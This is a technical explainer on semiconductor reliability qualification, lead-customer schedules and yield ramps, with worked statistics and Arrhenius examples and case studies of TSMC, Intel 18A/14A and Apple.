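JEDEC divides process qualification into two levels. Level 1 tests simple structures, like those in the table, for weaknesses in the technology itself. Level 2 stresses a working circuit, the technology qualification vehicle, under conditions that reflect expected products. According to Shauly, the vehicle includes large SRAM arrays, which grew from 2 megabits at 180 nanometres to 512 megabits at 16 nanometres. The foundry designs the vehicle and carries out both levels.

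Product qualification tests a particular chip in its package. The chip's designer can rely on the foundry's wear-out data, but must still check how well the chip withstands static electricity, whether a disturbance can trigger a damaging short circuit inside it, and whether it meets its electrical specification when hot and cold. Customers add tests for their own uses.

The distinction avoids much repetition. Under JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), a new chip in an already qualified family may need only one lot instead of three. The figures below come from the 2018 edition. JEDEC published a new edition in August 2025, and planners should check current test plans against it.

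### What 231 chips without a failure prove

The main level 2 test is high-temperature operating life. Engineers run the chips with the transistors at 125 °C or more and the supply voltage at or above the specified maximum. JEDEC asks for 77 chips from each of three non-consecutive lots, 1,000 hours of stress and no failures. The lots must come from the factory and process that will make the product, so good results from a development line do not fully qualify a production site.

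If a share *p* of all chips would fail the test, the chance that 231 randomly chosen chips all survive is (1 − *p*)²³¹. Setting this to 10% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/231) = 0.0099

If more than about 1% of parts would fail, a test would finish with no failures less than 10% of the time. Engineers express this as 90% confidence that no more than about 1% would fail.

A bound of 1% is loose. A process in which 0.3% of chips would fail has an even chance of passing, and for a 90% chance that share must be below about 0.05%. A company that plans to allow one failure needs to test 389 chips for the same assurance. For a single very expensive product, JEDEC permits a third of the usual sample, which loosens the bound to about 3%.

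Testing for failures in the first months of use requires a much larger sample but takes less time. To show fewer than 100 early failures per million at only 60% confidence, a company must stress 9,163 chips for 48 to 168 hours without a failure. For automotive chips, Shauly gives a minimum of 2,400 units with no failures and says companies typically test more than 5,000.

### How 1,000 hours can represent nine years

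Many failures depend on atoms or charges getting over an energy barrier, which happens more often when the chip is hot. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of stress represents:

AF = exp[(*Ea*/*k*)(1/*T*use − 1/*T*stress)]

Temperatures are in kelvin, and *k* is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. For an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, normal use at 55 °C (328.15 K) and stress at 125 °C (398.15 K):

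1. *Ea*/*k* = 0.7/(8.617 × 10⁻⁵) = 8,123 K
2. 1/328.15 − 1/398.15 = 0.000536 per kelvin
3. AF = exp(8,123 × 0.000536) ≈ 78

The 1,000-hour test then represents about 78,000 hours, or nine years.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.4 electronvolts the factor falls to 12, and the same test represents only 1.4 years. Showing ten years would take about 7,300 hours, or ten months. Texas Instruments' *Reliability testing* tells customers that devices passing its JEDEC-based tests are acceptable for most uses. JEDEC, however, warns that 1,000 hours does not necessarily demonstrate the required life, and refers readers to the wear-out tests for that evidence.

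Higher voltage can shorten the test further. The *Guideline for IC Reliability Qualification Plan*, from the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA, gives an example for a 3.3-volt automotive chip in which 1,800 hours of use at 50 °C is equivalent to 15.8 hours of testing at 125 °C. Raising the voltage by 10% as well reduces this to 4.2 hours. If the same factor applied to a 1,000-hour test, it would save about a month, although a leading-edge transistor may not tolerate the extra voltage.

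### When harsher stress misleads

Heat speeds up some mechanisms more than others, so a very hot test can produce a failure that would never matter in use. Suppose a chip can fail by cracking, with an activation energy of 0.4 electronvolts, or by voids in its metal, with an activation energy of 1.0. These invented lifetimes follow from the Arrhenius equation:

| Failure | Life at 55 °C | Life at 125 °C | Life at 175 °C |
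|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking | 10 years | 7,300 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Voids | 1,000 years | 17,500 hours | 680 hours |

Customers would see only cracks, but engineers testing at 175 °C would see voids first. If the engineers correctly converted the 680 hours using the voids' activation energy, they would predict a life of 1,000 years and miss the cracks. If they assumed an activation energy of 0.4 electronvolts, they would predict 3.4 years and might reject a chip that lasts ten years. To avoid both mistakes, they have to open the failed chips, identify the mechanism and test at more than one temperature.

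Too much heat can also hide a real weakness. JEDEC cautions that temperatures above 180 °C may suppress stress migration, in which mechanical stress opens gaps in the wiring. It also cautions that very hot storage tests may create voids where two metals meet. It advises against its standard conditions when engineers suspect a new failure mechanism or a failure caused only by the test's severity.

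Voltage causes the same difficulty. Suppose transistors last 100 hours at 1.2 volts and 400 hours at 1.1 volts. If life changes exponentially with voltage, they will last 5.8 years at 0.75 volts. If it follows a power of the voltage, they will last 20 years. Whether they meet a ten-year target thus depends on the formula. A measurement at 1.0 volt would help engineers choose between the formulas but would take much longer. Researchers have disagreed over which formula suits bias temperature instability in p-type transistors, and the symposium proceedings published by IEEE (2025) include a paper intended to resolve the disagreement.

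### TSMC's HSQ insulator

A process can pass every test and still be unreliable, as TSMC found at its 0.18-micrometre node. Shang-Yi Chiang, who joined the company in 1997 to run research and development, recalled the case in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022).

A chip is faster when the insulator between its wires has a lower dielectric constant. At the 0.25-micrometre node, TSMC used fluorine-doped glass deposited from a vapour. For the next node it switched to HSQ, a liquid glass that it spread over a spinning wafer and baked to drive off the solvent. HSQ was cheaper and left a flatter surface.

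HSQ passed TSMC's reliability qualification, and the company put it into production. A reliability problem appeared only when TSMC made chips in large volume. Around Christmas the team began putting the old glass back, working through the holidays, including Chinese New Year. The process came out late. Chiang later learned that Texas Instruments had used HSQ too, with the same result.

Chiang suspected that HSQ shrank differently from vapour-deposited glass as it baked, leaving a different mechanical stress, but said he could not explain the failure further. He did not say how many lots had passed qualification or what share of production failed, so several explanations are possible. One is that the three-lot test missed a fault that varied between lots. If one lot in 20 is weak, three randomly chosen lots will all be sound 86% of the time, however many chips the engineers test from each.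 The 1% bound holds only if failures are spread evenly through production. If none of the 231 chips has the weakness, analysing them cannot reveal it.

The experience influenced TSMC's choice of insulator at 0.13 micrometres. It chose Black Diamond, a vapour-deposited material from Applied Materials, while IBM and its partners adopted SiLK, another spin-on insulator. Chiang said he had refused to use spin-on materials again, and that IBM's choice later failed on reliability. According to Design & Reuse's *TSMC weighs pain versus gain in 130-nm technology*, a report from the time, his team had evaluated about 50 materials and was still considering SiLK and another spin-on product about six weeks before the deadline, which suggests the decision was less simple. TSMC then expected to spend the next year freezing and qualifying the process.

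### Tests in parallel and the cost of a late change

Most stress tests can run at the same time on different chips. While one set runs at 125 °C, others can sit in hot storage, go through repeated heating and cooling, or be held at 85 °C and 85% humidity. Several of these tests also last 1,000 hours, so a company with enough ovens and chips can finish them all in about six weeks.

Level 1 tests can start earlier. In the 80-layer example above, engineers can measure transistors at layer 30, which is 60 days before the wafer is finished. They still have to repeat some tests on finished wafers, because later heat or plasma may damage an insulator that was sound at layer 30.

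A hypothetical qualification with three lots started a week apart might take almost six months:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Wait from the first lot's start to the third's | 14 |
| Third lot's time in the factory | 96 |
| Packaging and first electrical test | 10 |
| 1,000 hours of stress | 42 |
| Interruptions for measurement | 4 |
| Final analysis and approval | 10 |
| Total | 176 |

The interruptions have their own row because IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025), an international version of JEDEC's operating-life method, excludes the time spent heating, cooling and measuring chips from the stress period. Removing the ten days of analysis and approval would shorten the schedule by 6%.

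Those 176 days don't necessarily all fall on the critical path. TSMC was already evaluating N2's reliability in 2023, two years before volume production. But if the final test fails, or a material is changed after that test has begun, engineers have to repeat much of the schedule.

The amount of requalification testing depends on the change. JEDEC recommends five tests for a new low-*k* wiring insulator and suggests considering two more. For a new gate insulator, it recommends five and suggests considering three more. For a change in lithography, it recommends only one and suggests considering four more. Opening a production line that has not yet qualified for the process also calls for requalification, which matters to a company that plans to start a node in two factories.

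Some changes need much less testing. To add a machine of an already qualified type, a study showing that its results stay within the normal range is enough. Changing a setting within the qualified production range does not count as a major change, so qualifying a wide range at the start can save months later. According to Shauly, a foundry that extends a process from 10 metal layers to 12 by repeating an existing type need not repeat electromigration tests, but it should check whether the taller stack bends the wafer or causes other damage.

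### Nanosheets and backside power

Nanosheet transistors wear out through the same mechanisms as earlier transistors, but the insulator around the sheets makes it harder for heat to escape. Hotter transistors age faster, so engineers may mistake the effect of self-heating for the effect of voltage during a stress test.

Companies have published little about how well nanosheet transistors last. In an abstract in the programme for the 2025 International Reliability Physics Symposium (IRPS), Zakariae Chbili of Intel wrote that nanosheet reliability was "not widely reported in the literature" and that the first 2-nanometre studies had appeared in 2024. The symposium's proceedings include work on hot-carrier damage in n-type nanosheets and a simulation that separates the effects of self-heating in p-type ones.

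The evidence on insulator breakdown is encouraging. An IBM abstract, *Channel material and inner spacer impact on gate stack TDDB*, reports robust lifetimes in stacked nanosheets with silicon and silicon-germanium channels, with and without inner spacers. The p-type transistors had less margin than the n-type ones. These were research devices, so the result shows that the structure can last but not that a particular foundry's version does.

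Manufacturers that stack transistors on top of finished circuits must also make the upper ones without overheating those below. Electronics Media's *CEA‑Leti to Showcase Integrated Expertise in Microelectronics Reliability at IRPS 2026* describes 2.5-volt transistors made below 420 °C that met a ten-year target for bias temperature instability, while versions with titanium nitride gates failed. These transistors are not nanosheets, but they show how a heat limit can rule out a familiar gate material.

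There is even less public evidence on the reliability of backside power. An Intel technology brief (2026) calls the company's 18A process "production-ready", but that label is no substitute for lifetime data. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025), which Intel engineers presented, describes how to locate faults in such chips. This is especially important in reliability work, because a test may produce only one failed chip and a careless cut can destroy the evidence.

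### What AI could shorten

AI could predict the outcome of a stress test from its first readings. If it correctly predicted at 168 hours that a 1,000-hour test would fail, engineers could stop the test and save about 35 days. A prediction of success would save less time because the accept rule still requires the full test or equivalent evidence, though managers could begin the next stage at their own risk.

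Such forecasts are sensitive to small errors. Threshold shifts often grow roughly as a power of time. Suppose a transistor has shifted by 10 millivolts after 10 hours and the limit at 1,000 hours is 30 millivolts. With an exponent of 0.20, the shift will reach 25 millivolts and the transistor will pass, but with an exponent of 0.25, it will reach 32 and the transistor will fail. At 100 hours the two cases differ by only 2 millivolts, so a precise measurement may help more than a better algorithm. Neither could forecast a mechanism that has not yet appeared in the data.

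Some recent work aims to use machine learning to evaluate ageing faster. *Accelerating NBTI Aging Evaluation via Physics-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2026) applies neural networks to bias temperature instability in p-type transistors. *SMART* (2026) combines machine learning with repeated random sampling to analyse ageing and process variation in digital circuits. A model trained on simulations will reproduce any error in their physics, so such tools may help designers set timing margins but cannot replace measurements on a new process.

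AI could also choose the stress conditions. Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026), in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, criticise fixed test plans for treating every device alike. Their software chooses the next voltage, current, temperature and duration after each measurement. The aim is a threshold shift of 90 millivolts, enough to estimate how the device ages, before insulator breakdown or electromigration destroys it. In simulation, the share of successful tests rose from 20% in the first 500 attempts to 54% in the last 500.

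The simulation made the task easier by giving the software the amount of damage already done to the insulator and wires. In a real test, an insulator may give little warning before it breaks down. The study was not designed to save calendar time. By its formula, an average device would need about 10,000 hours at the reference stress to reach the target shift, and the limit of 300 steps of up to 200 hours each allows a test to run for almost seven years. A useful next trial would use real devices and a deadline of a few weeks.

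A company can depart from the usual plan if its customers agree. JEDEC allows other sample plans and tests based on knowledge of a particular mechanism, and IEC (2021) offers guidelines with flexible sample sizes. But customers would have to trust the model behind a shorter test, and they have most reason to doubt it when a material is new and there is little past data.

When a chip fails, AI can compare its electrical data with earlier failures and suggest where to cut the chip to look for the cause. If finding the cause takes 30 days and a new qualification takes 176, halving the diagnosis time saves 15 days out of 206. Finding the weakness before the qualification lots start would avoid the whole delay. To find it that early, a model would need measurements from many production lots, including the unusual ones that a three-lot sample is likely to miss.

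## Working with lead customers and qualifying their products

A foundry can qualify a process with its own test chips, but it has nothing to sell until a customer's chip works on the process. Large chips take years to plan and design, so the first customers have to start while the process is still changing. The earliest and largest are called lead customers. Their schedules run in parallel with the foundry's, and each side repeatedly waits for the other.

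| Stage | Foundry's work | Customer's work | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early design rules | Measures its first transistors and drafts the rules | Estimates the size, speed and power of a future chip | The customer, for realistic device models |
| PDK 0.5 | Improves the integrated flow | Designs trial circuits | The customer, for the next shared test wafer |
| Shared test wafers | Makes the wafers | Measures its trial circuits | The customer, for wafers; then the foundry, for the results |
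| PDK 0.9 | Raises yield and refines the models | Commits a full team to the product | The customer, for proven circuit blocks |
| PDK 1.0 and tape-out | Fixes the rules | Assembles and checks the whole chip | The foundry, for a finished design |
| First silicon | Makes masks and wafers | Writes test programs | The customer, for wafers |
| Debugging | Holds some wafers partway through the flow | Looks for faults | The foundry, for a decision on new masks |
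| Product qualification | Supplies wafers from the production factory | Tests chips in their packages | Both, for the stress tests |
| Shipment | Increases output | Orders and sells chips | The customer, for enough good chips |

### What the PDK versions mean

Besides device models and design rules, a PDK contains programs that check a layout against the rules, and data on the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wiring. No common standard defines PDK version numbers. According to AnySilicon's *Intel Begins Work on 10A and 7A Process Nodes* (2026), early versions are usually good enough for a feasibility study, but serious planning for tape-out needs a more mature version.

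Intel explained the version numbers of its process design kit (PDK) in an interview that Design & Reuse reposted as *What Is the Intel 14A PDK 0.9*. Ben Sell, who leads development of the 14A node, said that many customers wait for version 0.9 before starting a design. A chip started then can enter production around the time Intel certifies the process. Version 0.9 is also based on measurements of real test chips, whereas earlier models can depend largely on simulation (Killian, 2026, *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9*). Version 1.0 means Intel is confident the process is on track for volume production.

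A customer with final design rules knows that its layout will not need to change, but not how many chips on each wafer will work, so its confidence in the node can be premature. Intel released PDK 1.0 for 18A in July 2024, according to Sell, and when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive eight months later, he found the node's yield very poor.

Even small changes between versions can create a lot of work. In a chip that runs at 3 gigahertz, each signal has 333 picoseconds to get through its path. If new models make every gate 3% slower, any path that used more than about 324 picoseconds now fails. A well-tuned design has many such paths, because designers save power by slowing down any path with time to spare. The team must find and repair them all, then check that the repairs have not broken anything else.

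### Shared test wafers and circuit blocks

Customers who want to try out a few circuits can share a set of masks. The foundry places their designs side by side on the masks, so that each exposure prints all of them. If the masks cost $15 million and 20 customers share them equally, each pays $750,000. The foundry normally starts these shared wafers on fixed dates. If the dates are three months apart, a team that finishes a day late is delayed by three months. The average wait for teams that finish at random times is about six weeks.

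Much of the space on these wafers goes to reusable circuit blocks, such as memories and high-speed data links, which chip designers often buy from specialist suppliers. The supplier has to redraw most blocks for each node and then show that they work in silicon. If a data link takes four months to design, five months to fabricate on a shared wafer (including the wait for the run to start) and three months to measure, it is ready a year after the supplier receives a usable PDK. A processor that needs the link cannot safely tape out before then, even if the rest of the design is finished.

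### First silicon and debugging

While the foundry makes the first wafers, the customer writes test programs and builds circuit boards. When the chips arrive, engineers switch them on, run simple operations and then try to start an operating system. They usually find some faults, and work out whether the customer or the foundry must fix each one.

A logic error appears on every chip under the same conditions because it is part of the design, and the customer has to correct it. If all the chips work but run slower than predicted, engineers compare them with the ring oscillators on the same wafers. Slow oscillators suggest the process is off target. If the oscillators match the models, the cause is more likely the customer's design or a layout that the models describe badly. Faults that differ from chip to chip are usually manufacturing defects, and the foundry looks for their source.

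The two sides may disagree about the answer because it determines who pays and who is held responsible for the delay. A foundry that makes its own products can settle the disagreement internally. A foundry and an outside customer need to agree in advance on what the foundry must deliver, such as a range of transistor speeds measured on named test structures.

### Qualifying the product

The customer can rely on the foundry's wear-out data, but must show that its own packaged chip meets its specification under all the conditions in which buyers will use it.

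Customers often ask the foundry for a lot in which some wafers have deliberately fast or slow transistors. A lot of 25 wafers might contain five groups of five: normal transistors, n-type and p-type both fast, both slow, and the two combinations of one fast type with one slow. Engineers test each group at three voltages and three temperatures, which gives 45 combinations. A chip that fails only with slow transistors at low voltage might still be saleable. The customer can raise the minimum voltage, which increases power consumption, or ask the foundry to keep production further from the slow limit. Otherwise, the customer has to change the design.

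The results also set the limits for the production test. If a chip must run at 3 gigahertz for years, the factory might test it at 3.1 to allow for ageing and measurement error. A wider margin protects users but rejects more good chips. Buyers such as server makers run their own tests before they order in quantity. The chip designer can shorten those tests only by providing samples early.

### The cost of one mask revision

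A serious fault may require new masks. If the fault is in the wiring, engineers may be able to correct it by connecting spare transistors that they placed across the chip for this purpose. The foundry can then use partly processed wafers that it set aside before the first changed layer. If the fault is in the transistors, the foundry has to start again with blank wafers.

The schedule below is invented and assumes, as before, 9.5 days for masks and 96 days in the factory. The wiring fault first appears at layer 41 of 80, so the parked wafers have half the flow left.

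| Step | No revision | Wiring revision | Full revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First masks and wafers | 105.5 days | 105.5 days | 105.5 days |
| Packaging and first test | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Debugging | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Correcting and checking the design | – | 15 | 15 |
| New masks | – | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Second time in the factory | – | 48 | 96 |
| Packaging and repeated tests | – | 30 | 30 |
| Stress tests, measurement and approval | 56 | 56 | 56 |
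| Tape-out to qualified product | 211.5 days | 314 days | 362 days |

A wiring revision therefore adds more than three months, and a full revision adds five. If the customer estimates a 35% chance of needing a wiring revision and a 15% chance of needing a full one, the average delay is 58.5 days. A plan with 58.5 days of slack would still be late half the time, because either revision takes longer than that. A plan with 102.5 days of slack could absorb a wiring revision, leaving a 15% risk of being late.

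The customer can start the stress tests during debugging, which saves up to 40 days if the chip needs no revision. If it does need one, the customer may have to repeat some tests on the corrected version. Intel labels full mask sets with letters, starting with A. Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, reported that Intel's Core Series 3 processor, made on 18A, reached the market on version A, so it avoided the longest delay in the table.

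### What each side gains from an early large customer

A large order lets the foundry fill its new machines and spread their cost over more wafers. It also produces far more data than qualification does. A three-lot qualification would usually miss a weakness that affects one lot in 20, but that weakness has a better than 99% chance of appearing at least once in 100 lots. A real product also contains unusual layouts and long timing paths that an SRAM array lacks.

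Phone processors have been good first products partly because they are small. At a defect density of 0.4 per square centimetre, the Poisson formula predicts a yield of 67% for a chip of 1 square centimetre and 4% for a chip of 8 square centimetres. A foundry can therefore sell phone chips when it would still have to throw away nearly all its large AI processors.

In return, the customer gets the new transistors before its competitors do, priority for scarce output and some influence over the design rules. It risks paying for designs and masks for a process that arrives late, has poor yields or is replaced by an incompatible successor. Preparing a second version for another foundry would limit that risk, but would require another layout, another set of circuit blocks and another set of masks.

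### Apple and TSMC

Apple has been the first large customer on several of TSMC's nodes. Jeff Williams, then Apple's chief operating officer, said at TSMC's thirtieth-anniversary event in October 2017 that talks began in 2010 over dinner at the home of TSMC's founder, Morris Chang. He said TSMC then invested $9 billion in a factory in Tainan, committed 6,000 people to it, and brought it up in 11 months. Although TSMC was already an experienced foundry, about four years passed between the first talks and the September 2014 release of the iPhone 6, the first iPhone with a main processor made by TSMC.

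The 3-nanometre node shows how a phone's launch date constrains the schedule of a new process. TSMC scheduled volume production for the last quarter of 2022, and Apple put its first 3-nanometre phone on sale in September 2023. Apple launches its main phones every autumn and needs millions of chips in stock by then. If a node misses that date by three months, the phone has to use an older process, and the new process may have to wait a year for its largest product.

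Apple also bore the risk of being the first customer for the 3-nanometre family. It designed chips for N3B and then had to make new designs for N3E, while companies that waited for N3E had to design only once.

Little is documented about what Apple pays TSMC. TSMC's largest customer, which its accounts do not name but analysts take to be Apple, provided 25% of its revenue in 2023. In August 2023 The Information reported that TSMC was charging Apple only for working 3-nanometre chips instead of for whole wafers. The companies have not confirmed this. If the arrangement existed, it moved the risk of low yields to TSMC. For example, if a wafer holds 600 chips and the price per good chip is set to bring in $20,000 a wafer at a yield of 80%, TSMC would receive $15,000 at a yield of 60%.

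### Intel as its own first customer on 18A

Intel can put its own processors on a new node before any outside company commits to it. Panther Lake, a laptop processor, was a lead product on 18A. In early August 2024, Intel (2024) announced that Panther Lake chips had left the factory and booted an operating system, less than two quarters after tape-out. PDK 1.0 had been released only weeks earlier, and wafers take months to make, so Intel must have taped out Panther Lake with an earlier version of the design rules. An outside customer would have taken a much larger risk by doing the same, because it lacked in-house access to the engineers who knew which rules were about to change.

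Management meant the processor to advertise the process to outside customers. On its *INTC Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Intel said it would be better placed to attract them once its own product was ramping in high volume. A year later Tan called the ramp "important validation". The ramp is good evidence that the process can make a complex chip, but weaker evidence that Intel can serve other companies, whose engineers depend on its documentation, on purchased circuit blocks and on standard design software.

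According to LaPedus in *5 Takeaways From Intel's Foundry Event*, Intel defined its 18A node with only its own products in mind. It then discovered in talks with potential customers that the process suited only a narrow set of high-performance chips, so it developed 18A-P, with a wider choice of threshold voltages, for customers making other kinds of chips. Early feedback from an outside lead customer might have revealed the problem while the design rules were still in draft.

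Intel began risk production of 18A-P in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter its foundry business earned $293 million from outside customers, about 5% of its $5.8 billion revenue. The figure covers all nodes and services, so it does not show how much came from 18A. In August the Japanese chip designer Socionext added 18A-P to its plans. But Hsiao (2026) noted in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that work on outside customers' programmes was still unfinished as of Intel's October earnings call.

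### Intel 14A, as of December 2026

For 14A, Intel involved outside companies much earlier. According to Intel, it had sent an early PDK to lead customers by April 2025, and several of them intended to build test chips. Tan said in May 2026 that customers had begun to receive version 0.5. Version 0.9 followed in the last week of October. Version 1.0 is planned for the first quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available*.

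The production dates have moved back and forth:

| Date of plan | Risk production | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 | Not stated |
| May 2026 | 2028 | 2029 |
| July 2026 | Second half of 2027, for Intel's own products | 2028 |
| December 2026 | 2027, for Intel's own products | No new date |

*Intel 14A Enters High-Volume Production In 2028* (Mujtaba, 2026) presented the July dates as moving the schedule up by a year. But *Intel Foundry Roadmap Update* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) had already given 2027 for risk production, and Tan said in July that Intel "remain[ed] on track". The May dates may instead have applied to outside customers. *Intel Accelerates 1.4nm Foundry Push, Targets Mass Production in 2029* (Joo, 2026) said that mass production would follow discussions with customers about their designs and the scale of production. Intel has published no separate schedule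 for outside customers.

Volume production of 14A in 2028 looks feasible for Intel's own chips. Intel had begun risk production of 18A by April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, at most nine months after PDK 1.0. By an outside count, mass production began in November 2025, 16 months after PDK 1.0. At the same intervals, 14A would enter risk production by the end of 2027 and mass production in the middle of 2028. An outside company that started a full design with PDK 0.9 and took 15 months would tape out at the end of January 2028. On the invented schedule above, it would have a qualified product in late August 2028 without a mask revision, or in late January 2029 with a full one. Most of the 14A chips that Intel makes in 2028 will therefore probably be its own.

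快科技's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (3 December 2026) reports only one firm outside commitment to Intel's 14A process, from Tesla, which has confirmed that its Terafab project will use it. The article gives no volume, delivery date or payment. It lists Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, AMD, Google and Qualcomm as reportedly evaluating the process. An evaluation commits a company to very little, since it can study a process design kit (PDK) and put a test circuit on a shared wafer for a small fraction of the cost of a product. A product tape-out would be much stronger evidence of commitment, and a payment for reserved capacity would be stronger still.

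Intel's own spending is better documented. Tan and Zinsner said in July that the company had decided in the second quarter to commit fully to a volume ramp in 2028, citing progress with outside customers and demand for Intel's own products. If an outside customer withdraws, Intel can still use the factory, but its customers may wonder who will get the wafers when supply is short. TSMC plans trial and volume production of A14 for the same years, according to TweakTown's *TSMC reportedly begins pilot production of 1.4nm chips on A14 node* (2026), so most of the companies evaluating 14A will have an alternative.

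### Customers who skip TSMC's A16

TSMC's A16 is essentially N2P, an improved version of N2, with the power lines moved to the back of the wafer. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* reports that TSMC had finished developing and validating A16 by August 2026, and that mass production was due to begin in the fourth quarter. Most customers are expected to skip A16, staying on N2P before moving to a further refinement called N2U and then to A14, according to a December article, Design & Reuse's *TSMC's roadmap shows most chipmakers moving from 2nm straight to A14*. The article relays an account of a TSMC forum in Munich where the company set out its plans.

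| Process | Volume production | Speed gain over N2P at the same power | Power saving at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 | 8–10% | 15–20% |
| N2U | 2028 | About 4% | About 10% |
| A14 | 2028 | Up to 14% | Up to 23% |

A16 is available sooner and outperforms N2U, but it moves the power lines to the back of the chip, which forces the customer to redesign. N2U can reportedly reuse N2P designs with little work. A14 has its power lines on the front, so a company that moved from N2P to A16 and then to A14 would change its power wiring twice in two years. Large AI processors gain most from A16 because they draw very high currents, and a few percent less power is worth a lot in a data centre. Phone makers have less reason to pay for the redesign.

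Neither article names an A16 customer, and the forecast that most will skip the process was relayed through several sources. If it is right, A16's volume will depend on a few AI chips and when they are ready. These chips also tend to be large, so the process has to reach a low defect density before it can make them cheaply. A16 shares much of its flow with N2P, which should help. Even so, supply will not begin as soon as process development ends, because the first customers have to finish and qualify their own products.

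### How much time faster design tools would save

In December 2026, TSMC previewed an AI Design Kit that combines AI agents with the foundry's expertise. Such tools could considerably shorten a customer's own design work, but a tape-out also depends on other things.

Suppose the customer needs 13 months of design work after receiving PDK 0.9. The data link described above takes 12 months, and PDK 1.0 arrives in month 4. Once the design, the block and the final PDK are ready, the team needs two more months to assemble and check the chip.

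| Case | Tape-out, in months after PDK 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 15 |
| Customer's design work takes half as long | 14 |
| Block supplier's design work also takes half as long | 12 |
| Ordinary tools, but PDK 1.0 slips to month 14 | 16 |
| Both design tasks take half as long, but PDK 1.0 slips to month 14 | 16 |

In the second case, AI removes six and a half months of design work but brings the tape-out forward by only one month, because the team finishes early and has to wait for the data link. If the PDK is late, halving the length of both design tasks does not bring the tape-out forward. After tape-out, the product still needs at least seven months of mask making, manufacturing and tests.

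A fast team, with only six and a half months of work, could instead use the spare time to wait for PDK 1.0 in month 4. It would still finish by the middle of month 11, before the data link is ready, and it would avoid reworking its design for changes between versions 0.9 and 1.0. Avoiding this rework is worth more on a new node than on a mature one, where the rules have stopped changing.

Better checking could also prevent mask revisions. If it lowered the chance of a full revision from 40% to 20%, it would save an average of 30 days, about the same as the table shows for halving the design work. Software can catch a logic error before tape-out, and perhaps a layout that resembles earlier failures. It cannot catch an error in the foundry's device models unless measurements from silicon have already revealed it, so its value depends on how soon the foundry can provide test wafers and how many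 customers' results it is allowed to use.

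## Ramping yield and output to volume

A customer with a qualified chip still needs enough of them to sell. The number of good chips that a factory makes each month is

wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield

A factory that finishes 5,000 wafers a month, with 400 chips on each and a yield of 50%, makes a million good chips a month. With 10,000 wafers and a yield of 75%, it makes three million. Yield rises as engineers remove defects, and wafer output rises as the company installs machines, so the two ramps depend on different people and have different delays. A gain in one can partly make up for a shortfall in the other. At a yield of 80%, for example, the factory would need only about 9,400 wafers to make three million good chips.

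### Finding and removing the causes of loss

Engineers begin by ranking the causes of lost chips. An inspection machine might find 200 particles per wafer after one step and 40 after another. If 5% of the first group and 50% of the second ruin a chip, the first step ruins about 10 chips per wafer and the second about 20, so the second step is the higher priority even though it leaves fewer particles. Engineers estimate these percentages by comparing each particle's position with a map of the chips that fail the final test.

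For an invented process with a D0 of 1.0 per square centimetre, the ranking might look like this:

| Cause | Contribution to D0 |
|---|---|
| Missing contacts | 0.30 |
| Particles from a deposition chamber | 0.20 |
| Shorts in the lowest wiring layer | 0.15 |
| Damage near the wafer's edge | 0.10 |
| Dozens of smaller causes | 0.25 |

Engineers trace the missing contacts to the process step that causes them and test a fix on split lots, as they do during integration. If the fix works, they add it to the flow and watch later lots in case the improvement fades or the change causes a new fault elsewhere.

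Halving the number of missing contacts would lower D0 by 15%. Halving the chamber particles in the same cycle would bring the total reduction to 25%.

### How fast defect density falls

If each learning cycle lowers D0 by 15%, a process that starts at 1.0 takes ten cycles to fall below 0.2. At 25% per cycle, it takes six. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, the Poisson formula gives a yield of 37% at a D0 of 1.0 and 82% at 0.2.

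| Fall in D0 per cycle | Cycles needed | Time at three cycles a year | Time at four cycles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 40 months | 30 months |
| 25% | 6 | 24 months | 18 months |

At the slower rate of defect removal, moving from three cycles a year to four saves ten months. Staying at three cycles but removing 25% of the defects in each saves 16 months. A team therefore gains more by fixing two large causes of defects per cycle instead of one than by getting its results a month sooner.

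A constant percentage is probably too optimistic for the end of a ramp. Once the large causes are gone, the team may have to fix ten small ones to get another 15%. New machines and new products also bring new defects. But a volume factory starts new lots every day, so several teams can work on separate causes at once.

Companies rarely publish enough data for an outsider to calculate their learning rate. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes Intel's finance chief as saying that it had not seen such performance since its 22-nanometre node. This is encouraging for 14A, but the nodes it is being compared with include the 10-nanometre node, which was years late.

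### How volume helps and slows learning

A fault that affects one wafer in 5,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in any given month on a development line running 500 wafers a month, but will appear about three times a month in a factory running 15,000.

Higher volume also lets engineers measure small differences in yield. Suppose one etch chamber out of 20 lowers yield by two points, and yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of five points. Engineers need about 100 wafers from that chamber to be confident it is worse than the others. If the chambers share the work equally, the factory processes those wafers in four days, while the development line takes four months.

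But a full factory has long queues, and experimental lots wait in them too. The table uses the earlier example of a flow with 32 days of raw process time and 24.5 days for masks, analysis and decisions. The multiples of raw process time are assumptions.

| Load on the factory | Time in the factory | One learning cycle | Ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (2 times raw process time) | 64 days | 88.5 days | 29 months |
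| Busy (3 times) | 96 days | 120.5 days | 40 months |
| Nearly full (4 times) | 128 days | 152.5 days | 50 months |

A company that fills its factory too early can therefore make more wafers and still wait longer for a good yield. Longer queues also let more wafers pass through a faulty step before anyone tests the first one. If the factory starts 500 wafers a day and the electrical test comes 20 days after a bad etch, 10,000 wafers are at risk. A 30-day delay raises that number to 15,000.

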